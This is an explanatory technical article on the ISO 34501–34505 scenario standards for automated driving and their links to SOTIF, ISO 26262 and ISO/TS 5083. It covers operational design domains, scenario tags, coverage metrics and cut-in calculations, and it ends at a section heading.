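# ISO 34501 to 34505: test scenarios for automated driving and their use in SOTIF and ISO/TS 5083 validation

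## The two committees, their standards and how the documents refer to each other

ISO 34501 to ISO 34505 are five international standards on test scenarios for automated driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of driving automation, which starts at Level 0. A Level 3 system drives by itself but needs a person who can take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the five standards. It also publishes ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083, the safety standards for which scenario tests supply evidence. All these standards are voluntary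 unless a law or a contract makes them binding. ISO sells the full documents and provides only samples for free, usually the table of contents, the scope and the first definitions.

### Why distance alone is not enough

Showing that an ADS is safe by driving it and counting crashes requires a very long test distance. If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a developer needs that probability to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/λ kilometres without a fatal crash. Suppose, as a round figure, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. The developer must then cover 300 million kilometres without one. A hundred cars averaging 80 km/h day and night would need more than four years, and a single fatal crash would raise the required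 distance to about 474 million kilometres. Any software update during those years would also raise doubt about whether the earlier distance still counts.

Distance is also a poor measure of what happened along the way, since most motorway driving is uneventful. When ISO 34502 appeared, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) wrote in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) that developers of assisted driving had relied on accident data, dashboard camera recordings and long test drives. To use such material for an ADS, they first had to decide which speeds and distances of other vehicles to test, and whether they had too much or too little data for a given scenario.

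In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations, vary them on purpose and repeat them after every software change. A simulator can run a thousand dangerous lane changes before a test car meets one on the road, but the result can be no better than the set of scenarios. ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022), ranks scenarios ahead of test procedures, equipment and criteria in its introduction because the evaluation depends on how representative the scenarios are. METI acknowledged that the types of scenario can become almost unlimited. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport directorate DGITM, aims for the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations and stresses feedback from vehicles in service. Road driving therefore still has a role in showing how often situations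 occur and in finding some that nobody had written down.

### Functional safety and SOTIF

Suppose a car with a Level 3 motorway ADS is travelling in the right-hand lane, and a slower van moves in front of it from the lane to its left. Engineers call this a cut-in. The ADS can fail here in two different ways.

In the first case, an electrical fault in the brake control unit blocks the command to brake. This is a matter of functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. In the second, every component works as specified, but the camera software recognises the van a second too late because the van is white and the sun is low behind it. This is a matter of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.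 A backup circuit helps against the electrical fault, but the recognition problem requires better sensing or a rule that the ADS does not operate in such light.

Functional safety engineers can start from a list of components and ask how each one fails. Scenarios matter most for assessing how a working system handles traffic and weather, because no such list exists of all the conditions it could face.

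### Who writes what

All these documents come from ISO's technical committee for road vehicles, TC 22, which dates from 1947 and has its secretariat in France. Two of its eleven subcommittees, SC 32 and SC 33, share the work. SC 32 covers vehicles' electrical and electronic components, functional safety, cybersecurity and software updates. SC 33 covers vehicle dynamics (brakes, steering, wheels and suspension), automated driving and collision avoidance.

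| Document | Working group | Purpose | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | SC 32/WG 8 | Functional safety | Second edition 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | SC 32/WG 8 | SOTIF | June 2022 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | SC 32/WG 13 | Achieving and demonstrating the safety of a Level 3 or 4 ADS | April 2025 |
| ISO 34501 | SC 33/WG 9 | Vocabulary for test scenarios | October 2022 |
| ISO 34502 | SC 33/WG 9 | Framework for evaluating safety by scenarios on limited-access highways | November 2022 |
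| ISO 34503 | SC 33/WG 9 | Taxonomy for the operational design domain, the conditions in which an ADS is designed to function | 2023 |
| ISO 34504 | SC 33/WG 9 | Tags, or labels, for sorting scenarios into categories | 2024 |
| ISO 34505 | SC 33/WG 9 | Evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases | June 2025 |

The purposes in the SC 33 rows follow the scope texts in iTeh's *ISO/TC 22/SC 33/WG 9*, a catalogue page of a standards distributor.

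The division is partly historical. ISO set up WG 9 in 2018 inside a subcommittee that already wrote test methods for brakes and driver assistance. That subcommittee's name mentioned only vehicle dynamics and chassis components until TC 22 added "driving automation systems testing" in September 2022. WG 13 dates from February 2021. The Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan (JSAE), which represents Japan in TC 22, explains in *Road Vehicle Standardization 2022* (2022) that WG 13 was placed in SC 32 because SC 32 already covered functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity. JSAE acknowledges that an ADS consists of more than electronics, but considers these three subjects the foundation of any safety review.

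Some countries have influence in both subcommittees. Japan runs the secretariat of SC 32 but made its largest contribution to the scenario series in SC 33, where it proposed ISO 34502 using results from SAKURA, a METI research project on safety evaluation. Germany runs the secretariat of SC 33 and leads WG 8 and WG 13 in SC 32. China leads WG 9. In May 2023 the Chinese automotive research centre CATARC presented *Test scenarios of automated driving systems* (2023), a report on the group's progress, to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. A Japanese expert presented ISO 34502 at the same session. The United Kingdom is a participating member of both subcommittees, and its standards body, BSI, circulated the draft of ISO 34505 in June 2024 as *BS ISO 34505 Road vehicles* (2024).

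METI dates all five WG 9 projects to September 2018, but ISO's formal project for ISO 34505 began only in September 2022, which helps to explain why it came out last.

### From a scene to a test case

A scene describes the road, the weather, and every vehicle and person at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes in which the subject vehicle and others interact during driving. In the example in ISO 34501, a pedestrian steps into the street, which triggers the scenario, and the subject vehicle should slow down and stop until the pedestrian has crossed. A test scenario is a scenario intended for testing an ADS.

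Engineers write scenarios at four levels of detail. Here is the cut-in at each level, with invented numbers.

| Level | Content | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language | On a straight motorway, a slower van changes from the left-hand lane into the lane of the subject vehicle, a short way ahead of it. |
| Abstract | Formal relations that a computer can read, still without values | Van in the adjacent left lane and ahead; speed of van lower than speed of subject vehicle; van then changes to the subject vehicle's lane and stays ahead. |
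| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Subject vehicle 80–130 km/h; van 60–100 km/h; gap when the van crosses the lane marking 10–60 m; road dry or wet. |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Subject vehicle 110 km/h; van 80 km/h; gap 25 m; road wet. |

The step from a logical to a concrete scenario matters because the values chosen can determine whether the ADS can avoid a collision by braking. In the concrete scenario above, the car closes on the van at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, and would reach it in three seconds. If the ADS starts to brake after one second, 16.7 m remain, and gentle braking of about 2.1 m/s² is enough. If the initial gap were 12 m and nothing else changed, only 3.7 m would remain after one second, and the car would need to brake at about 9.5 m/s², more than tyres can normally deliver on a wet road. Both cases belong to the same logical scenario, so a developer's report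 that an ADS "passed the cut-in" is of little use without the values.

A test case adds what a laboratory needs to run the scenario and judge the outcome. The published summary of ISO 34505 lists its contents as an identifier, a test objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and expected results. For the cut-in, the objective could be to show that the ADS avoids contact with vehicles that change lane ahead of it. The platform could be a simulator, and the expected result could be no contact.

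Ordinary language is also a weakness at the functional level, since two engineers can read "a short way ahead" differently. SC 33 is working on ISO/PAS 34507, which covers a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English with fixed sentence structures, for the functional and abstract levels. ISO lists it at stage 30.60, where the comment period on the committee's draft has closed. The project started together with ISO/PAS 34506, on the qualification of virtual test environments. Japan wants both to be consistent with ISO 34502, according to JSAE's *自動車の標準化 2024* (2025).

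### What the references oblige a user to do

A normative reference in an ISO standard makes some or all of another document's content a requirement. A company that claims conformity with the standard has to obtain the other document and meet the parts that apply. If the reference gives a year, that edition applies; otherwise the latest edition does. A bibliography entry or an informative annex does not create this obligation.

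The scenario standards are formally tied to the safety standards. Developers have to apply ISO 34502 together with ISO 21448, and ISO 34505 lists ISO 21448 and parts of ISO 26262 among its normative references. In 2022, JSAE described ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as "main assumptions" of ISO 34502. According to the published scope of ISO 34505, its scenarios are used to evaluate functional safety and SOTIF. These summaries do not specify which clauses users must follow.

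ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems — Design, verification and validation* (2025), does not normatively reference the scenario series in return. Clause 2 of its sample reads, "There are no normative references in this document." Related standards appear in Annex C, which is informative. Judging by its headings, clause 5.7 classifies other standards and explains how to apply those on safety. It may well recommend the scenario series, but that would not make the series a requirement.

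A team that starts with the cut-in test and follows ISO 34505 therefore cannot leave out SOTIF. But one that starts with the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, can follow ISO/TS 5083 with its own scenario catalogue, without using ISO 34502. An assessor who reads that a developer followed ISO/TS 5083 still has to ask where the scenarios came from. Leaving the link optional is defensible, because ISO 34502 applies only to limited-access highways, and a binding reference to it would not suit the city robotaxis that ISO/TS 5083 also has to cover.

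Differences in vocabulary are a smaller problem. ISO 34501 has no normative references either. A note in it says its definition of a scenario is an "editorial rework" of the one in ISO 21448, with the same intended meaning. The introduction warns that other terms might not match those in ISO 21448 or ISO 26262, because WG 9 defined its terms for describing scenarios, while other groups defined theirs with safety in mind. The definitions of "ADS" also differ slightly. In ISO 34501 the term covers Levels 3 to 5. In ISO/TS 5083 it covers Levels 3 and 4, with a note that parts of the system can be outside the vehicle. A test team that considers only equipment in the car could therefore leave out a remote server that the safety case includes in the ADS.

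### Contact between the committees

Formal liaison in ISO gives one committee access to another's documents. According to the official pages of both subcommittees, SC 33 has access to the documents of SC 32, but SC 32 is not on the list of committees with access to those of SC 33. An earlier scope statement for SC 33, in iTeh's *ISO/TC 22/SC 33*, listed three committees with which it needed liaison, and SC 32 was not among them.

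Coordination can also happen through the parent committee, TC 22, since ISO lists an automated driving coordination group directly under it. According to the resolutions of its September 2022 meeting (ISO, 2022), TC 22 approved a report from the group and expected interim results in the second quarter of 2023. The resolutions do not give the group's membership or findings. In Japan, JSAE has a study group on automated driving standards that draws on the national committees behind TC 22, so people who follow SC 32 and SC 33 can exchange information there. The public committee pages show no joint meeting of the two subcommittees and name no expert who sits in both. Informal contact may still exist, since ISO does not publish the membership of its working groups.

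### Revisions under way

A third edition of ISO 26262 was in preparation by October 2024. JSAE's lists of current work from that autumn include no revision of ISO 21448 or ISO 34502, but the lists are now two years old. ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years, so ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 are both due for review by 2027.

ISO/TS 5083, which replaced the 2020 technical report ISO/TR 4804, is changing sooner. ISO marked it for revision on 1 December 2025, seven months after publication, and opened the new project the same day. JSAE had expected work to begin on turning the technical specification, a document type ISO uses for subjects still in development, into a full international standard, but the new project still has "TS" in its number. WG 13 can now reconsider the reference list with the whole scenario series in print. ISO 34505 was published two months after the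 first edition of ISO/TS 5083.

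## Specifying where the system may drive and labelling scenarios

Before anyone can choose test scenarios for the motorway ADS, its developer has to write down where and when it may drive. These conditions form its operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503 (2023) provides a taxonomy of operating conditions and requirements for the format of an ODD. The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

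### Writing the ODD

The taxonomy starts with three top-level attributes. Scenery elements are fixed in place, such as roads and traffic lights. A drawbridge counts as scenery because its location stays the same, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are the weather, the atmosphere and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the subject vehicle. Each attribute has sub-attributes. For example, scenery elements include the drivable area, which has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface.

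A developer who selects an attribute accepts all the predefined sub-attributes below it, even without naming them. An ODD that includes "rainfall" therefore covers a cloudburst as well as drizzle. In the standard's example, an ADS can handle only light rain, under 2.5 mm/h, so its developer has to specify the ODD at that finer level. Similarly, everything inside a zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it, so an ODD that names a whole city includes its tram lanes by default.

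Some limits depend on other conditions. ISO 34503 gives the example of an ADS that may drive at up to 70 km/h without rain but only 40 km/h in rain. Clause 12 covers the format for such conditional statements, along with inclusion, exclusion and objective boundaries, but only its headings are public.

The *OpenODD Concept Paper* gives a fuller public explanation. It was published by ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and tool vendors that writes data formats for vehicle testing. In restrictive mode, the ODD includes only what the developer lists, whereas in permissive mode it includes everything in the taxonomy that the developer does not exclude. ASAM points out that a permissive ODD with no entry for lane width would include lanes 1.5 m wide, which a normal-sized car is unlikely to manage. Restrictive mode is the safer choice for a safety case, because the ADS stays switched off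 in any condition the developer forgot to list.

Here is a short ODD for the motorway ADS, with invented limits apart from the rain threshold.

| Type | Statement |
|---|---|
| Mode | Restrictive |
| Include | Motorways with right-hand traffic and clear or temporary lane markings |
| Include | Dry or wet road surface; day or night, with the sun at any height |
| Include | All vehicles allowed on a motorway |
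| Include | Subject vehicle at 0–110 km/h |
| Include | No rain, or rain under 2.5 mm/h averaged over one minute |
| Exclude | Motorways with active traffic management, such as variable speed limits |
| Conditional | Where lane markings are temporary, subject vehicle at no more than 80 km/h |

A complete version would also cover wind, temperature, fog and connectivity. The exclusion is necessary because ISO 34503 divides motorways into those with and without active traffic management, and "motorways" alone would include both. "The sun at any height" includes the low sun that delayed recognition of the white van in the earlier SOTIF example. The developer has to show that the ADS can handle low sun or exclude it from the ODD.

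ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for every attribute, but a number alone may not be enough. The rain limit in the example ODD also needs an averaging time. If 2 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and the next fifty are dry, the average is 2 mm/h over the hour, which is inside the limit, but 12 mm/h during the shower, which is far outside it. The standard allows time limits in a boundary, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. In the United Kingdom, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) offers free guidance on applying ISO 34503. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, its scope includes examples of how to describe wind and rainfall over space and time.

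### The ODD and the place of deployment

ISO 34503 uses three more terms for sets of operating conditions.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions for which the developer designed the ADS | The statements above |
| Target operational domain (TOD) | Conditions in which people will expect an ADS to operate | One particular motorway, all year |
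| Current operational domain (COD) | Conditions around the vehicle at this moment | Motorway, rain at 1.8 mm/h |
| Operational domain (OD) | Any set of operating conditions, real or artificial | The weather that a test track can reproduce |

The general term OD is useful because people often say "ODD" when they mean the real world. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes many misunderstandings to ambiguous earlier definitions and many others to the lack of a term such as OD.

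Clause 5 of ISO 34503 first describes the TOD as often a superset of the ODD (ODD ⊆ TOD), but later states that the ODD of any ADS operating within a TOD is expected to be a superset of that TOD (TOD ⊆ ODD). It then states that either can be true, depending on the design and requirements.

On the first reading, the TOD describes the conditions that occur at the place of deployment, such as snow on a motorway, whether or not the ADS can handle them. The designer has to identify the conditions in the TOD that fall outside the ODD and give the ADS a safe response to each. On the second reading, the TOD is a requirement, such as one a city council might set when it buys a shuttle service. The designer then has to widen the ODD until it covers the TOD, or persuade the council to relax the requirement, for instance by allowing the service to be suspended in snow.

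The drafting history helps to explain the conflict. The 2022 ISO draft contained only the first reading and defined the TOD as real-world conditions that an ADS "may experience". The published edition defines it as conditions in which an ADS "will be expected to operate". A snowstorm meets the draft definition, but not the published one if the operator suspends the service. The published definition suits the new reading, but ISO kept the older description in clause 5. When a developer states that an ODD covers the TOD, an assessor needs to ask which meaning the developer used.

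The second reading is hard to satisfy for a privately owned car, since the owner can take it onto any motorway in any weather. Often neither the ODD nor the TOD contains the other. For example, the ODD may include dry heat that never occurs on a northern motorway but exclude the snow that falls there every winter. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD covers every occurrence in a TOD, so even an ADS with a very broad ODD needs a fallback. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, left measuring how much of the TOD an ODD covers to future research.

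### Noticing the boundary in time

The scope of ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements, but clause 7.2 requires that the ADS or a dispatcher be able to compare the ODD with the COD. The clause also calls for forecasting, so that the ADS has enough time to respond before it reaches an ODD boundary. If an ODD exit is imminent, the ADS should ask the user to take over, move to a minimal risk condition such as a controlled stop, or continue in a degraded mode.

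The standard's speed example shows why forecasting matters. If rain begins while the ADS is driving at 70 km/h, braking gently at 1 m/s² takes about eight seconds and 127 m to bring it down to 40 km/h. The ADS is outside its ODD for that distance unless it slowed down before the rain started.

Developers can also derive the boundary from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes software that does this and can check during operation whether a new sample falls within the ODD. It calculates an affinity value, a graded measure of how well the sample fits the recorded conditions. The method could help when engineers cannot list every relevant combination of conditions. But ASAM calls for a yes-or-no boundary, so someone still has to choose a threshold. ISO 34503 also requires an ODD that the driver or dispatcher can understand.

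### From the ODD to test scenarios

An ODD contains no events, so the motorway ODD includes vans but not a van changing lane. To make a scenario, a test engineer takes part of the ODD and adds the behaviour of other traffic and the desired behaviour of the ADS. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) criticise ODD specifications for leaving out what an ADS must demonstrably do within its domain, and propose 21 behavioural competencies for highways, urban roads and hubs. ISO 34503 refers to a "behaviour library" for adding behaviour to the ODD, so the criticism is more about missing content than a mistake in the ODD concept.

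Engineers can then use the ODD to sort scenarios. In the concrete cut-in from the previous section, the car travels at 110 km/h and the van at 80 km/h, with a gap of 25 m on a wet road. Engineers also need the rainfall rate to classify this scenario, because the ODD limits rainfall and a road can stay wet long after the rain stops. At 1 mm/h, the scenario lies within the ODD, with the car exactly at the ODD's maximum speed. The logical scenario allows the car 80–130 km/h, so every variant above 110 km/h is outside the ODD. Three variants at 100 km/h show what else the engineers need to test.

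| Rain during the cut-in | Position | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 mm/h | Inside the ODD | The ADS avoids contact and continues |
| Rising from 2 to 4 mm/h | Across the boundary | The ADS avoids contact and asks the driver to take over |
| Steady at 6 mm/h, with the ADS off | Outside the ODD | The ADS rejects the driver's attempt to switch it on |

The second case is demanding because the ADS has to handle the van and the handover at once. The third guards against misuse. ISO 34503 also requires comparing the whole scenario set with the ODD to analyse coverage, but its clause on scenarios gives no formula.

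### Tags, trees and the inclusion rule

A library may hold thousands of scenarios for different ODDs, so engineers need a way to find the relevant ones. ISO 34504 (2024) provides labels for scenarios, called tags, and arranges them in trees from general to specific. The main tags for the cut-in in light rain would be as follows.

| Part of the scenario | Tags |
|---|---|
| Van, type and action | Vehicle → goods vehicle; driving forward → keeping speed; changing lane → right |
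| Van, initial state | In front; to the left → in the adjacent lane; similar direction; slower |
| Van, role | Leading → final role |
| Subject vehicle | Driving forward; following lane |
| Road | Motorway; straight; divided; right-hand traffic |
| Weather | Light rain |

The public sample ends before the weather tags, so "light rain" here follows the wording of ISO 34503. The tags do not include the gap or the car's speed, so an engineer still needs those values, for instance to check the scenario against the 110 km/h limit.

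A scenario category is the set of all scenarios to which a given collection of tags applies. Write T(X) for the tags that define category X. Category Y includes category X when every tag of Y is also a tag of X:

T(Y) ⊆ T(X)

In the standard's example, category Y has the tag "daytime" and category X has the tags "daytime" and "heavy rain". Y includes X because X has all of Y's tags ({daytime} ⊆ {daytime, heavy rain}). Adding tags makes a category smaller, so a dry daytime scenario belongs to Y but not to X.

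Each tag also has to stay attached to the vehicle it describes. If a scenario contains a truck and a passenger car, a plain list of tags that includes "changing lane" does not show which of them changes lane. When a computer compares tags as plain sets, a van tagged only "goods vehicle" will not match the broader tag "vehicle", so it needs both tags.

The two standards use similar trees, but a general term means something different in each. Listing "rainfall" in an ODD means the ADS must handle every kind of rain below it in the tree. In a scenario category, a general tag such as "vehicle" leaves the type open, so a test with one passenger car fits the category but gives little evidence about trucks or buses.

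### Why the same tags may not match

Many tags have no fixed numerical meaning. Under ISO 34504, users may apply "faster" to any higher speed or set a threshold. The standard's example threshold is 1 m/s, presumably relative to the subject vehicle, for at least one second. The standard illustrates "in front of subject" with a bus and six cars. One car is clearly in front of the bus and one clearly is not, but the answer for the other four depends on whether the user compares front ends, rear ends or centres.

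De Gelder and colleagues used the tags "faster" and "slower" only for differences above 5 m/s. Suppose the car drives at 110 km/h and the van at 100 km/h, a difference of 2.8 m/s. A database with no threshold would tag the van "slower", but one with the 5 m/s threshold would not. An engineer who searches both databases for cut-ins by slower vehicles would find this scenario only in the first. Database owners can prevent this by publishing their thresholds with their tags.

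Extensions are another source of mismatch. Both standards let users add entries that do not conflict with the existing ones. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), which studies how vision-language models perceive driving conditions, used part of the ISO 34503 taxonomy but had to add concepts to describe complex scenes in enough detail. Two teams that add concepts separately can end up with different terms for the same condition.

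Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, criticise ISO 34503 and similar taxonomies for relying on natural language without a standard way to exchange ODDs between tools. They wrote the taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 m and has no default for the direction of travel, so the user has to choose one. These checks catch missing or out-of-range entries, but they cannot show that the ADS can handle the conditions listed.

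ASAM has since closed much of the exchange gap with OpenODD 1.0.0, released in April 2025, which provides a common data model for the ODD, TOD, COD and OD (ASAM, 2025). Users can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, in the text format YAML or in ASAM's scenario language, and translate between these forms. OpenODD complements ISO 34503, which supplies the taxonomy. ASAM's OpenLABEL, which ASAM dates to 2021, is a format for labelling sensor data and storing scenario tags. Both ISO standards refer to OpenLABEL, and its tags include ODD attributes, so an engineer can search a scenario library by ODD.

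The European project SUNRISE connects separate databases through a shared interface. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that users can search them as if they were one. The combined results are comparable only if the label "slower" has the same meaning in every database.

### Measuring coverage with tags

De Gelder and colleagues turned tags into a coverage score. Let L be the set of tags, C the set of scenario categories, N(l, c) the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, and n the number wanted for each combination. Then:

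Coverage(n) = [1 / (n · |L| · |C|)] · Σ Σ min(n, N(l, c))

The sums run over all tags and categories. Suppose a database has 500 cut-ins by day and 4 in heavy rain, and the developer wants 10 of each. The score is (10 + 4) / 20, or 70%. Because of the minimum in the formula, the extra daytime scenarios don't make up for the shortage in heavy rain.

The team tried this on more than 40,000 km of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the subject vehicle and looked for ten categories of scenario, finding 2,992 cut-ins among others. With 18 tags and n = 10, coverage was 100%, but only about 75% of the moments in the data belonged to any of the ten categories. In the rest, the subject vehicle had no other vehicle around it or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised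 the 75% to 100%.

Neither score means much without its list of tags and categories. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" could give full coverage of time but miss important events. Their 18 tags described the type, position and movement of vehicles, and none concerned the weather. A developer could therefore reach 100% on the same tags without any scenarios in rain, even though rain is one of the main limits of the example ODD.

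The formula also counts each tag separately. Ten cut-ins by trucks and ten in rain give a full score even if no truck cuts in while it is raining. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated tests is adequate, also measures coverage of pairs of tags, because failures often arise when context and behaviour combine. The number of pairs grows quickly, since 18 tags already form 153 pairs for each category, some of them impossible.

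*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) criticises the taxonomy itself, arguing that an ODD needs more general concepts than trees, and points to ontologies, which also record logical relations between entities. In the example ODD, the rule for temporary markings links a lane attribute under scenery to a speed under dynamic elements, and no single branch contains both. The conditional statements in ISO 34503 can express this link in the ODD, but a coverage score that counts tags one at a time will still miss it. Tests with temporary markings and tests above 80 km/h can each fill their quota without any test of the ADS approaching roadworks at 110 km/h.

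## Deriving critical scenarios and turning them into test cases

Even with good coverage of the ODD, a test engineer has to decide which scenarios are dangerous enough to test and what counts as a pass. ISO 34502 provides a process for both decisions on limited-access highways, meaning motorways and similar roads that vehicles can join and leave only at fixed points. Its scope excludes misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity. The earlier test in which a driver tries to switch the ADS on in heavy rain therefore needs another basis, as does any test of whether drivers notice a request to take over. The cybersecurity exclusion is less strict. ISO/SAE 21434 covers finding possible attacks, but once engineers know of one, such as stickers on a traffic sign that mislead the camera, they can test the ADS against it like any other scenario.

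### The process step by step

| Clause | Step | In the cut-in example |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Set safety test objectives | The ADS avoids every cut-in crash that a careful driver would avoid |
| 4.3 | Specify the relevant scenario space | Motorway cut-ins within the ODD, with ranges for speeds and gap |
| 4.4 | Derive critical scenarios from risk factors | A slower car cuts in at a short distance, in low sun or on a wet road |
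| 4.5 | Derive test scenarios that cover the space | Cut-ins from the whole range, including some that look harmless |
| 4.6 | Choose concrete scenarios and allocate them to platforms | 2,000 combinations in a simulator, 20 of them also on a test track |
| 4.7 | Run the tests | Record gap, speeds and braking in each run |
| 4.8 | Evaluate the results | Compare the runs with the objective |

Only the headings and short descriptions of clauses 4.3 to 4.8 are public, so the right-hand column is an illustration. The process loops back to an earlier step if the ADS fails and its developer changes the software.

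A critical scenario contains at least one risk factor, a condition that raises the probability or severity of harm. In a hazardous scenario, harm occurs unless something other than the ADS prevents it. A close cut-in is critical for any ADS, but hazardous only for one that brakes too late or too weakly. Much of the testing determines which critical scenarios are also hazardous. Clause 4.5 guards against gaps in the list of risk factors, which can contain only those somebody thought of. An informative annex covers random testing within set limits as a way to find factors missing from the list.

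### A maximum rate or a reference driver

A safety test objective is a safety property of the ADS that a set of tests has to demonstrate. Developers derive it from a regulation, ISO 21448 or a general principle of acceptable risk. One such principle is a positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

One criterion is a maximum rate of unsafe behaviour. For example, the perception software might be required to pass on a wrongly perceived object less than once in 1,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 hours without a single case, by the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes.

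The other form is a reference model of a competent and careful human driver, and the ADS has to prevent any accident that this driver would prevent. A single run can show a failure. However, the objective does not limit the number of crashes that the reference driver could not have avoided. An ADS that passes slow queues at 110 km/h will encounter more of these situations than one that slows down beforehand, and both could meet the objective. A developer who uses a reference driver therefore has reason to set a maximum crash rate as well.

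### Perception, traffic and vehicle control

ISO 34502 has separate annexes for three classes of critical scenario. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* that the classes correspond to the stages of a typical ADS, which perceives its surroundings, plans a response and then controls the vehicle.

- **Perception:** something disturbs the sensors, such as reflected light or an object at the roadside.
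- **Traffic:** the road layout or another road user creates the danger, as in a cut-in.
- **Vehicle control:** something makes a manoeuvre harder to carry out, such as a strong wind or an unevenly loaded car.

Engineers can combine the classes. For example, a white van cutting in is a traffic problem, low sun behind it adds a perception problem, and a gust of wind would add a control problem. If there were ten perception factors and five control factors, and each scenario included at most one of each type, the standard's 24 traffic scenarios for general vehicles would produce 24 × 11 × 6 = 1,584 combinations, not counting variations in speed and gap.

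The perception class covers physical limits that apply to a type of sensor. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), successor to the industry work behind ISO 34502, includes in this class overexposed camera images and raindrops that reflect the beam of a lidar, a laser distance sensor. Determining whether a trained network fails to classify a van that the camera shows clearly requires analysis of the system itself.

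### Which cut-ins a careful driver could avoid

Suppose the subject vehicle drives at 100 km/h and a car at 70 km/h cuts in ahead of it. As in the earlier cut-in by the van, the closing speed v is 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), and a gap g of 25 m gives a time to collision g/v of 3.0 s. A reference driver who starts to brake after a delay τ needs a deceleration of

a = v² / [2(g − vτ)]

to match the other car's speed just before contact. With a delay of 0.75 s, the cars close by 6.25 m before braking starts, which leaves 18.75 m and requires about 1.9 m/s². With a gap of 10 m, only 3.75 m remain and the driver would need about 9.3 m/s². If the driver can brake at no more than 7.6 m/s², the 25 m cut-in is preventable and the 10 m cut-in is not. The boundary lies at 10.8 m.

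The assumed values are close to those of performance model 1, a driver model in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems at up to 130 km/h. That model also has a delay of 0.75 s, and its maximum braking on a road with good grip is 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). But its driver first spends 0.4 s evaluating the risk, and the braking takes 0.6 s to reach full strength. These additions move the boundary considerably.

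| Assumption, at a closing speed of 30 km/h | Smallest gap without a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.75 s delay, then 7.6 m/s² at once | 10.8 m |
| The same, with braking that builds up over 0.6 s | 13.2 m |
| The same, with 0.4 s of evaluation after the car reaches the gap in question | 16.5 m |

The last row is a worst case because the evaluation starts when the other car drifts more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, often before it crosses the marking. The 25 m and 10 m cases keep their labels throughout, but a 12 m cut-in changes from preventable in the simple calculation to unpreventable once the calculation includes the time braking takes to build up.

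The regulation's performance model 2 describes a driver who anticipates. This driver also has a delay of 0.75 s, but brakes in proportion to the danger, up to 6 m/s². The model's formulas give 4 m/s² for the 25 m cut-in and the full 6 m/s² at 10 m, which is too little if the reaction starts only at that point. Since this driver can react while the other car is still moving towards the lane, the outcome also depends on that car's lateral speed. The two models can therefore classify the same cut-in differently, and a developer has to state which one sets the boundary.

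Both models are guidance, but a separate, binding paragraph requires the system to avoid a cut-in crash when the time to collision exceeds v/12 + 0.35 s, with v in m/s, provided that the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s. The time to collision is measured when that car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the marking. At 30 km/h the limit is 1.04 s, or 8.7 m. The 10 m cut-in has a time to collision of 1.2 s, so the system has to avoid a crash that the reference driver could not. Under the United Nations text, automated systems are expected to prevent some crashes that a human could not. A test team that used performance model 1 as its only pass criterion would accept a crash that the regulation prohibits.

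The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sorts events by whether they are preventable and whether they are reasonably foreseeable. Developers can judge foreseeability from recorded traffic.

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | Any accident shows insufficient safety | The ADS should reduce the harm |
| **Unforeseeable** | Developers should collect cases and improve the ADS | Society has to respond, for instance through insurance |

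The association's safety evaluation covers only the top left cell. The association also excludes situations in which danger is still developing, such as driving behind a truck whose load looks likely to fall, because it considers anticipation a matter for competition between manufacturers. This exclusion is questionable because a careful driver would drop back from the truck, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires anticipatory behaviour when a critical situation could become imminent.

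### Writing the traffic scenarios as formulas

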